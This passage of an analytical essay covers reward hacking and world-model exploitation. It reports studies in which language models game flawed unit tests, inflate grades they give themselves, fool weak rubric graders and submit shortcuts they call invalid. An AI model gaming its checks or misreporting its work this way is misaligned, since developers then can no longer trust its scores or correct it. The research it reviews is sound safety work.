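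A planted case may also differ from real cases even when nobody recognises it as planted. In chemistry, ASTM warns that an instrument can be accurate on pure compounds but less accurate on the mixtures that customers send in. JCGM calls the missing property *commutability*. A reference material is commutable if the results of two measuring procedures are related in the same way on that material as on ordinary samples. To test a staged theft for commutability, the designer would check whether the reward agrees with an inspector's verdict as often on staged thefts as on real ones. That requires some real thefts that the inspector has caught.

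JCGM adds that, in a given measurement, a laboratory can use a given reference material for calibration or for quality assurance, but not both. The designer therefore needs one set of staged thefts for fitting the readout and another for testing it. The test set loses its value once the designer uses it to correct the readout, or once the agent trains on rewards that depend on it. New sets cost money, and they can include only the methods of theft that somebody has thought of.

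## Optimisation against an imperfect world model

A belief-based reward can mislead an agent even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with one. Suppose the vault has a chute to a second safe that no camera covers, and the designer accepts either location for the diamond. The training data for the world model that computes the reward contain three uses of the chute, and the diamond happened to arrive each time, so the model gives a diamond sent down the chute a 0.99 probability of arriving. In fact, half of the diamonds get lost on the way. Guarding the diamond earns an average reward of 0.9 and the chute earns 0.99, so the agent uses the chute. The camera correctly shows an empty pedestal. The fourth premise of the argument for belief-based rewards, that the model is accurate where the optimiser goes, is false in this case.

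### Selection error

Even a model whose errors average out to zero will usually overrate the plan that a planner picks. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is also the one with the largest positive error because the plans are all worth the same. That estimate averages about 2.5.

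This is the *optimizer's curse*, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the effect as *σ* · *m*_N, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*_N is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
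|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Auctions have the same structure, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate still beats choosing at random, despite selection error. If the true values of the 100 plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate averages 3.55 and the chosen plan's true value averages 1.77, compared with 0 for a random plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the disappointment. One compares the winning estimate with the value of the truly best option, which here gives 3.55 − 2.51 = 1.04. The other compares it with the true value of the option chosen, which gives 1.78 and is the measure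 a designer needs when the agent is about to carry out the plan.

A Bayesian who knew how much the plans and the errors vary would halve every estimate in this example, and the chosen plan would then be worth its estimated value. This is why an agent cannot, on average, game the probabilities of a correct model. A learned model may include wrong assumptions about how its errors vary, and then the correction is wrong too.

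Unequal errors cause a more serious problem. Suppose all 100 plans are still worth 0, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90 familiar plans and 1 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. The planner will then pick one of the unfamiliar plans, where the model is least reliable, about 99 per cent of the time.

### Typical plans and selected plans

A test on typical data can easily miss errors that a planner will find. Suppose a model correctly assigns rewards of at most 0.9 to 999 plans in every 1,000 and wrongly assigns a reward of 1 to the other. A designer who checks 100 plans at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. A planner that compares 5,000 plans from the same collection has a 99 per cent chance of encountering at least one bad plan, and it will then choose a bad plan because it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

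Training a policy makes the mismatch worse, because the policy keeps changing and may behave in ways that the test data did not include. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, uses the standard term *model exploitation* for the result, in which a policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and earns high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give a good example of a model error that a policy could exploit. They had a person play the video game Minecraft inside several learned world models, which generate each new frame in response to the player's mouse and keyboard. In a model called Oasis, the player would place a few blocks and the model would then fill in large structures that the player had never built. This is annoying for a human player, but a policy trained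 inside Oasis to build walls could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the model to generate the rest.

For this reason, the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging learned environments by whether policies rank in the same order in them as in the real environment, as well as by picture quality and the likelihood of recorded data.

### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

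Two theoretical papers study such rankings directly. The earlier one, about rewards, is the background to the later one, about world models.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward function with a proxy. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the expected total reward of policy *π* under the true function and *J*₂(*π*) its expected total under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some *π* and *π*′ with

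*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

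That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The better proxy scores the first policy at 0.6 and the second at 0, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.

The general theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. It also assumes that the policy set contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy that results from small enough changes to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and both are non-trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies identically. A non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently from a non-trivial true reward is therefore always hackable. This still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly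 deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain open sets. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists under mild conditions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward function fixed and varies the transition model, which predicts next states. Let *T* be the true transition model and *T̂* the learned one. They are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains some *π* and *π*′ with

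*J*_T(*π*) > *J*_T(*π*′) and *J*_T̂(*π*′) > *J*_T̂(*π*).

Exploitation in this sense requires the model to rank a worse action above a better one, and a model can be wrong without doing that. For example, a model might estimate that the diamond has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a night with the lens taped, when the true chance is 50 per cent. If its estimate for guarding the diamond is 90 per cent, guarding still ranks higher.

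With more than two plans, avoiding every reversal is hard. Suppose the agent can also lock the vault and leave.

| Plan | True chance that the diamond stays | Chance according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lock up and leave | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tape the lens | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model ranks the three plans correctly. But it ranks locking up below a policy that guards with probability 0.4 and otherwise tapes the lens. This policy keeps the diamond safe 66 per cent of the time, and locking up is better in reality.

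The main theorem is that such a reversal always exists under conditions like those for rewards. It requires that there are finitely many states and actions, all states are reachable, the agent discounts future rewards, and the policy set contains an open set. It also requires that neither transition model gives every policy the same value, and that the two models do not rank all policies identically. The same corollary for nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies follows.

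The proof had to be new because a policy's value is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. It uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the policy's true value and lowers its value under the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two values always rise and fall together there. The hard part is showing that the two values must then give the same ranking of all policies, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

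The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. In the vault table, the loss is only 0.04. Skalse and colleagues likewise concede that a hackable reward proxy may never get hacked, but they cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then collapsed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the reassuring result for rewards over finite sets of policies has no general counterpart for world models. The counterexample consists of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order. This rules out a wrong but unexploitable ranking, but it also rules out exploitation, so the counterexample is less alarming than it sounds.

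### A safe planning horizon

Since small reversals seem unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when large ones are impossible. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies is reversed and each model sees a gap of more than *ε* between them. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 per step. The accuracy of the model enters as *δ*, the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities for any state and action. (Total variation is the biggest difference in the probability that the two can give to any one event.) No policy set is then *ε*-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor, is at most

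*H* = ½ · [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

| Worst-case model error *δ* | Safe horizon if *ε* = 0.1 | Safe horizon if *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 steps | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 10.6 steps | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 steps | 101 steps |

Making the model 100 times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. Hafner and colleagues trained an agent with a discount factor of 0.997, or an effective horizon of 333 steps. If the theorem applied to that agent, the model's worst-case error could be no more than about 9 in a million to rule out reversals larger than one step's full reward.

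The bound is the tightest possible for a given *δ*, but most models will produce smaller reversals than it allows. In two worked examples with a horizon of 10 steps, the bound allowed reversals of 8.79 and 8.52, out of a possible total reward of 10. The largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

Measuring *δ* is the larger problem in practice. The guarantee covers the plans an optimiser selects only because *δ* is the worst error anywhere, which ordinary data can't reveal. A model of the vault might predict every guarded night perfectly and still have a *δ* of 0.49, because it gives the chute a 0.99 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5. The theorem also doesn't yet cover partially observable environments, which are the ones where belief-based rewards matter.

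It further assumes that the reward function is correct. A belief-based reward adds the errors of a learned readout, and Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the two kinds of error separately. For a given policy, the gap between true and predicted total reward is at most

*ε*_rew / (1 − *γ*) + *C* · *ε*_dyn,

where *ε*_rew is the worst error in the predicted reward and *ε*_dyn is the worst error in the predicted next state. With *γ* = 0.9, a readout that is wrong by up to 0.01 at every step can put the total out by 0.1. The factor *C* depends on how sharply the next state, the reward and the action respond to small differences in the state. The bound requires deterministic dynamics and responses gentle enough that small errors fade instead of growing. It held in all 525 numerical tests, but at the median it was about 65 times too large.

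De Font-Reaulx distinguishes random noise in a reward signal, which averages out, from systematic bias, which doesn't. Timor and colleagues also prove that this distinction holds for a standard training method. A fixed readout gives a state it misreads the same wrong reward every time, so its errors act as bias even if they average to zero across all states.

More data may reduce error in the reward readout faster than in the world model. In a synthetic environment, the reward model's mean squared error fell in proportion to the number of samples raised to the power −0.96, while the dynamics model's fell with an exponent of −0.11. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, and halving the dynamics error takes about 545 times as much. Both rates were measured on held-out data from the same source, not on the states an optimised policy would visit.

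### Training in imagination

Researchers now routinely train agents on belief-based rewards in this exposed form. In *training in imagination*, a world model starts from a recorded situation and predicts what would follow, and a learned readout supplies the rewards. The policy learns from these predictions and rewards. No new sensor readings enter during this process, so even an intact camera cannot correct the model.

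The Dreamer agents are the best-known line of this work. Dreamer 4, described by Hafner and colleagues, has one network that compresses video frames into vectors and a second that predicts the next vectors from past vectors and actions. A small readout, the reward head, predicts rewards from the second network's internal state, and the policy uses that same network. The training data were 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, with labels for events such as mining a block. The agent did not interact with the game during the final training phase.

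Two parts of the design guard against overly optimistic predictions. Half of the clips for learning the tasks showed somebody succeeding at one, and a world model trained on those clips would predict success too often. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the predictions only on the other half, a uniform sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". They also penalised the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself that imitates the human players.

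Dreamer 4 played 1,000 episodes of the real game, each 60 minutes long. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and mined a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that learned by imitation from a pretrained vision-language model made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Training in imagination also beat the imitation-only version of Dreamer 4, so much of what the policy learned from imagined rewards was true of the real game. Part of the reason is that the world model is good. A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 of 16 inside the large version of Oasis. However, its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. With longer or harder optimisation, the policy might learn to exploit flaws like these inventory changes.

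In robotics, some designs replace the reward head with a *latent success classifier*, a small network that takes the world model's internal state as input and outputs whether the task is done. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) takes its version from an earlier method, *DiWA* (2025). Each task has its own classifier, trained on demonstrations of that task, with the states after completion as positives and a sample of the other states as negatives. In imagination, the policy receives a reward of 1 for each step that the classifier labels as done. The episode stops once the classifier's confidence exceeds 90 per cent, so the policy can't keep collecting reward for a finished task.

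The classifier worked well when the world model also worked well. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks, Tharwat and colleagues used a world model trained on play data from the same environment. Training in imagination raised average success on eight tasks from 63.7 to 79.8 per cent when the robot learned each task separately, and to 74.8 per cent when it learned them in sequence. On a real robot arm, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points from a base of 50 to 55 per cent, though with only 20 trials per task. All of these success rates were measured in the simulator or on the real robot, not by the classifier.

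For another set of tasks, from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, they used a general-purpose world model called A2World that had never been trained on those tasks. They first checked the model by comparing a policy trained to imitate real demonstrations with one trained to imitate A2World's replays of the same actions.

| Tasks | Success after imitating real demonstrations | Success after imitating imagined replays |
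|---|---|---|
| Spatial (in A2World's training data) | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| Goal (in A2World's training data) | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Object (in A2World's training data) | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| Long (in A2World's training data) | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Eight LIBERO-90 tasks (new to A2World) | 74.9% | 19.6% |

Because of the last row, they chose not to train a reward model on A2World's internal states. The robot learned the new tasks in the simulator itself, using the benchmark's own success signal, and used A2World only to rehearse old skills so that it wouldn't forget them. Rehearsal needs plausible states but no reward, so the policy has no reward to exploit.

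Checking that a model reproduces expert demonstrations is sensible, since a model that can't is surely unfit for optimisation. But passing the check shows only that the model is accurate on expert behaviour, which is again typical data. Nobody tried optimising a policy inside A2World, so the claim that the policy would have exploited it is probably right but untested.

### What the remedies cost

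The simplest remedy is to keep imagined episodes short, so that errors have little time to accumulate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for robot hands in *DexWAC*. Their world model predicts only the state at the end of each short sequence of actions, and a readout scores that state. After they updated the model with 50 real attempts per task, training on short imagined episodes raised average success on a simulated benchmark from 65.5 to 67.8 per cent, and from 47.8 to 52.9 per cent on the two-armed tasks.

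A short episode ends before most consequences arrive, so these systems add a *critic*, a learned estimate of all the reward still to come. The critic can be wrong too, and the optimiser can exploit its errors just as well. Liu and colleagues also use their critic to choose the best of four or eight candidate actions. If the candidates were equally good, the winner's score would be too high by 1.0 standard deviations of the critic's error with four candidates and 1.4 with eight. The small number of candidates limits this selection error but doesn't remove it. Without a critic, an agent that plans one night ahead has no reason to avoid a plan that loses the diamond on the second night.

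An uncertainty penalty lowers the estimated reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, suppose the planner subtracts 2.5 standard deviations of error from each estimate. It now picks a familiar plan about 94 per cent of the time. But the penalty excludes good unfamiliar plans as well as bad ones. If one of the unfamiliar plans were really worth 2, far more than any other, the planner would still reject it more often than not.

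*HaWMPO* (2026) applies a penalty of this type to robot policies, reducing the influence of imagined segments with severe hallucinations. The method can only penalise errors it detects. Several models trained on the same three lucky uses of the chute might all predict that the chute is safe, and a penalty based on their disagreement would then be close to zero. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends letting a policy learn only from situations that the model's data support, but adds that passing such a check doesn't establish any real-world gain.

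A related remedy ties the policy to behaviour that people have already recorded, as the frozen copy does in Dreamer 4. Tharwat and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger tie on a task where the robot turns off a light bulb. They report that the weaker tie can lead the policy to exploit the world model and perform poorly in the real environment. The stronger tie gave faster learning and higher final success, but they expect that an even stronger one would keep the policy from improving on its starting point. That limitation is acceptable for a robot that already succeeds half the time, but it is a serious drawback for a designer who wants plans that nobody has thought of.

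New real-world data can correct a model's errors directly. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) train a policy until it exploits the world model or the reward model, run that policy on the real robot, and retrain the model on the results. They repeated this seven times for a humanoid robot that had to grasp and lift a box. This took 4.4 hours of recording, on top of 16.5 hours of ordinary play data. That is little data for its effect, since every hour covers situations that an optimiser has already sought out. They could then train the policy from scratch inside the model, without tying it to human demonstrations.

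The method requires somebody to carry out the bad plans. This is harmless with a box on a table, but with a real diamond and a real chute it would lose diamonds, so the designer would have to use worthless stones. After each retraining, the readout may also no longer match the model, as the previous section described. A new policy can also find new errors, so seven rounds may be enough for one task but too few for a stronger optimiser.

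New recordings also correct only the errors they show. When the robot fails to lift the box, its camera shows the box still on the table, so the error in the model's prediction is visible. A photograph taped over the vault camera's lens causes no visible error, so more footage of it will not change the model. Somebody has to look inside the vault to correct a reward that rates this plan too highly.

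## Graders and language models that can influence their own scores

Hibbard's argument for belief-based rewards assumes that the agent infers the state of the world with its own model. If the agent tapes a photograph over the lens, the taping becomes part of its history, so it stops treating the picture as evidence and its reward falls. Language models rarely get their rewards this way, because their developers usually use a separate *grader*, which may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another language model. The reward then depends on what the grader infers about an answer, and doesn't fall just because the trained model's own activations represent the answer as wrong.

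### Two inferences about one vault

Suppose a grader sees only the camera's picture and has no record of what the agent did to the lens. In every other respect the grader is ideal. Its model includes the fact that a taped camera always shows a diamond, and the exact share of nights, *q*, on which the agent tapes the lens. When the picture shows a diamond, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(diamond | picture) = [0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*] / [0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*].

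The agent receives this probability as its reward, or 0 if the picture shows an empty vault.

| Share of nights with a taped lens, *q* | Reward for a picture of a diamond | Average reward for guarding | Average reward for taping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

In every row, the agent gets a ninth more reward for taping than for guarding, because taping always produces the rewarded picture and guarding produces it only nine times in ten. Yet the grader is right on average. When the agent tapes on half the nights, the mean reward is 0.70, and the diamond is there on 70 per cent of nights. In the earlier example, a correct model removed the motive to tamper because its probabilities were right on average for each action. Here they are right on average only for the mixture of the two actions,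 because the grader can't tell which one the agent took. For the agent, a belief-based reward from such a grader is therefore an observation-based reward. To remove the motive to tamper, the grader needs a record of the taping as well as a correct model.

Everitt and colleagues noted that an agent has more incentive to tamper with the reward function's sensors when its own sensors are separate, because the tampering then doesn't distort what the agent observes. Similarly, a language model loses no information when its answer misleads a grader.

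### When the model writes its own grade

Letting a language model grade its own work does not restore Hibbard's condition, because the stated grade is an output that training can push in whatever direction increases reward. A belief state, by contrast, follows from the history and the world model, and the agent does not choose it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* applies its proof that tampering beats honest work to a language model that grades its own answers. Each action is a pair (*y*, *g*), where *y* is an answer and *g* is a grade between 0 and 1, and the reward is *g*. The model can give any answer a grade of 1, however bad the answer is, so the policy that maximizes reward always gives a 1.

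The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In the control condition, an external check set the reward. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

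On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, where inflating the grade earns nothing. Control over the reward can therefore account for about 0.37 of the inflation in Selfgrade, and the rest is overconfidence.

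"Accuracy" here is a ROUGE score, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. It is a weak measure of quality because a good summary in different words gets a low score. Some of the measured inflation therefore comes from comparing two different scales. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that earlier researchers used such overlap scores as rewards and got disfluent text that scored well. The results for film reviews are smaller but cleaner, because each review has a known label. Inflation there was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

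The reward in the Selfgrade condition didn't depend on the answer, so nothing in training favoured good answers. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The experiment shows that a model learns through training to influence its own score when nothing prevents it, but most graders are harder to influence than the one used here.

### What a model learns about its grader's blind spots

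Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a grader that the model can influence only through its answers. They trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three planted weaknesses. One weakness allows a program to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They used a complete set of tests, not used in this training, as a substitute for the true outcome. It is a better substitute than a ROUGE score because behaving correctly on many inputs is most of what makes a program correct.

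The main model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a pass rate of 0.86 on the flawed tests. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 of training, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 per cent of its solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues studied what the model learned before the hacks became common. They looked for three abilities and measured each in three ways. Two other language models scored the reasoning text that the model wrote while solving a problem, and its replies to direct questions about a fixed solution. For the third measure, the researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activations that matched each ability.

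| What the model shows | First clear in activations | First clear in replies to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses whether a solution does the task | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicts what the flawed tests will accept | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Identifies a way to pass them without doing the task | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. The model also came to describe hacks differently in its reasoning. At step 40, it described 82 per cent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged 11 per cent as incorrect. By step 200, it described 14 per cent as correct and acknowledged 74 per cent as incorrect. In one late example, the model wrote "This is not solving the problem", added that the tests would accept the program anyway, and submitted it. A reward based on the model's own assessment would have been low here, but the reward was based on the tests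 and was high.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The scale for the first ability measures how clearly the model assesses a solution, not whether the assessment is right, so a confident mistake can get full marks. The model can't have been a good judge of hacks at step 27 if it was still labeling most of them correct at step 40. The shift in its reasoning is better evidence that its own verdict began to differ from the grader's.

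The three methods are not independent. Beigi and colleagues calculated the activation directions from the scores for the direct questions, so those two methods were bound to agree to some extent. The direct questions are also leading. One asks whether there is a concrete mechanism by which the solution could pass a "proxy evaluator" while failing the task. Nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms in the replies were missing from the reasoning text. Beigi and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that the model doesn't disclose, but the questions may have prompted some of it. Human annotators agreed with 92 per cent of the judges' scores, which shows that the judges apply the scale as people would, but not that the scale measures what the model has learned.

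An intervention gives stronger support. When Beigi and colleagues removed the activation directions for all three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems that didn't mention an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Ordinary failures increased, so the researchers don't recommend this as a remedy.

Switching to the complete tests at step 180 cut the hack rate from 0.40 to 0.03, but the model kept its ability to hack. The combined score from the direct questions stayed near 0.73, and when the flawed tests came back 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

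### Grading against a list of criteria

Medical advice has no test suite. For open-ended questions, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question, and have a language model check an answer against it. With positive weights *w*ₖ, and *g*ₖ equal to 1 if the grader marks criterion *k* as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*R* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the model's answers against rubrics. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

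At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. Under the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with no upward trend. Typical mistakes were crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that only implied something it should have stated.

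The share of newly credited criteria that are wrongly credited can rise even if exploitation doesn't. Suppose a careless grader wrongly credits 60 new criteria between any two checkpoints. If the number of real improvements falls from 100 to 30 as learning slows, the share rises from 38 to 67 per cent, although the model has found no new way to mislead the grader. The two reward curves are better evidence of growing exploitation, because the weak grader's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and constant errors wouldn't produce a widening gap. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader also lost a quarter of its gains after step 200.

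Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts, using different rubrics and answers from older models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored just over 80 in both subjects, so the panel was no better at reproducing expert verdicts. The weak grader was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5. The comparison therefore supports the finding about the weak grader, but it is harder to say which was right when the panel overruled the strong one.

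A grader can also apply a rubric faithfully and still reward worse answers. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

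The size of that reversal depends partly on the researchers' instructions to the panel. When the panel judged answers without the rubrics, the researchers told it to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. A comparison by doctors who weren't given those instructions would be more convincing.

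One of their measurements uses the trained model's own probabilities and no grader. The model writes answers *o* with the rubric in view, and the researchers compute

Δ = average of [log *P*(*o* | question) − log *P*(*o* | question, rubric)],

per word fragment. Δ approaches zero as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes with the rubric. Within each training run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. Under the weak grader it stopped improving midway, though the training reward was still rising. The model's probabilities therefore carried information about its progress that the grader's score lacked. Nobody was rewarding the model for Δ, however, and it might become less informative if somebody did.

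### Telling agents that shortcuts don't count

A designer might simply forbid a shortcut that a model can recognise. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tried this with seven AI agents built on since-superseded models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to build statistical models that predict a target from 50 numbers, and could check their scores on a public test set as often as they liked. A hidden test set showed whether the gains were real. The study did not train the agents' underlying models, so it shows tendencies they already had.

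In one task, each row of data belongs to an *entity*, such as a device, and the target is

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise.

The numbers *x* account for about 40 per cent of the variation in the target, the entity's own offset *b*ₑ for another 40, and noise for the rest. Every entity in the public test set also appears four times in the training data, so an agent can average those four targets and recover most of the offset. This doesn't work on the hidden set, which contains only new entities. A second task has near-duplicate rows that share a target. In a third, the targets are coin flips, so nothing can predict them.

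Two language models judged 57.1 per cent of runs to be reward hacking, on average. The prompt in half the runs included a rule that an improvement "does not count as a success" if it seems to depend on leaked data, duplicates, overlapping entities or a similar shortcut. The rate was 60.2 per cent without the rule and 54.0 per cent with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. The rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Among matched pairs of runs that hacked under both prompts, the share in which the agent wrote that its method was invalid rose from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent with the rule, but the agents still submitted the solutions.

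The hidden test set is a good stand-in for the true outcome, because Prasad and colleagues generated the data and know which gains can carry over. Their definition of *hacking* is more debatable. Their judges were told to include ordinary optimisation that happens to settle on a shortcut. An agent that uses a nearest-neighbour method, a standard technique that copies the target from similar rows, would therefore count as a hacker even if it never noticed the duplicates. Agents without the extra rule were not told to ignore which entity a row belonged to, and their instructions described the goal as getting the lowest error. The 54.0 per cent figure is more informative, because those agents had been told what the designer didn't want.

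Prasad and colleagues also write that agents name the shortcut or question the method in a large majority of the runs where they cheat. In their detailed count, the figure is 59 per cent, and it reaches 92 per cent only if general remarks about overfitting count as awareness.

### Whether measurements of reward hacking agree

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* gave the same verdict on 93.6 per cent of runs, and a judge from a third model family produced a similar overall rate, but all three worked from the same instructions and evidence, including the hidden scores. People who labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases agreed with each of the original judges on 19 of 25. Gehrmann found a similar pattern when two language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. The models agreed with each other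 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human raters, which suggests that the models respond to the same features of the text.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measure hacking without using judges. They give agents text-based games and a set of files with planted temptations, such as a hidden solution or an opponent's private instructions, and a program records whether the agent takes one. This makes the count reliable, though not necessarily valid. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent was only exploring, and the program misses hacks that don't involve a planted temptation.

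If reward hacking were one general tendency, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Four models appear in both benchmarks.

| Model | Hack rate according to Roth and colleagues | Hack rate according to Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its *BAITBENCH* runs, but excluding those runs doesn't change the order. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but results within the games are consistent with this finding. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of trials but edited the opponent's input in under 6 per cent. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour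 in another. An average hack rate may therefore be a formative score, one that combines separate habits, and a designer should be cautious about treating it as a sign of one underlying disposition.

### Learning the scoring key

School examinations offer a useful comparison, although the theory behind them concerns people. Suppose two candidates sit a 40-question multiple-choice paper, one having learned the subject and the other having memorised the answer key. Both score 40, so the examiner can't tell them apart by their scores. The examiner could leak a key with ten wrong answers and mark the paper with the correct one. The candidate who learned the subject would still score 40, and the one who relied on the leaked key would score 30. A candidate who knows the subject but expects marks for matching the leaked key would also score 30, much like the late-stage model that submits a program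 it has identified as wrong in its own reasoning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, do something similar to language models. They write synthetic articles and textbooks that describe what graders reward and what some other party wants, then train two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader rewards a feature *f*, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, and the developer prefers its opposite. The other version reverses the two. The measure is

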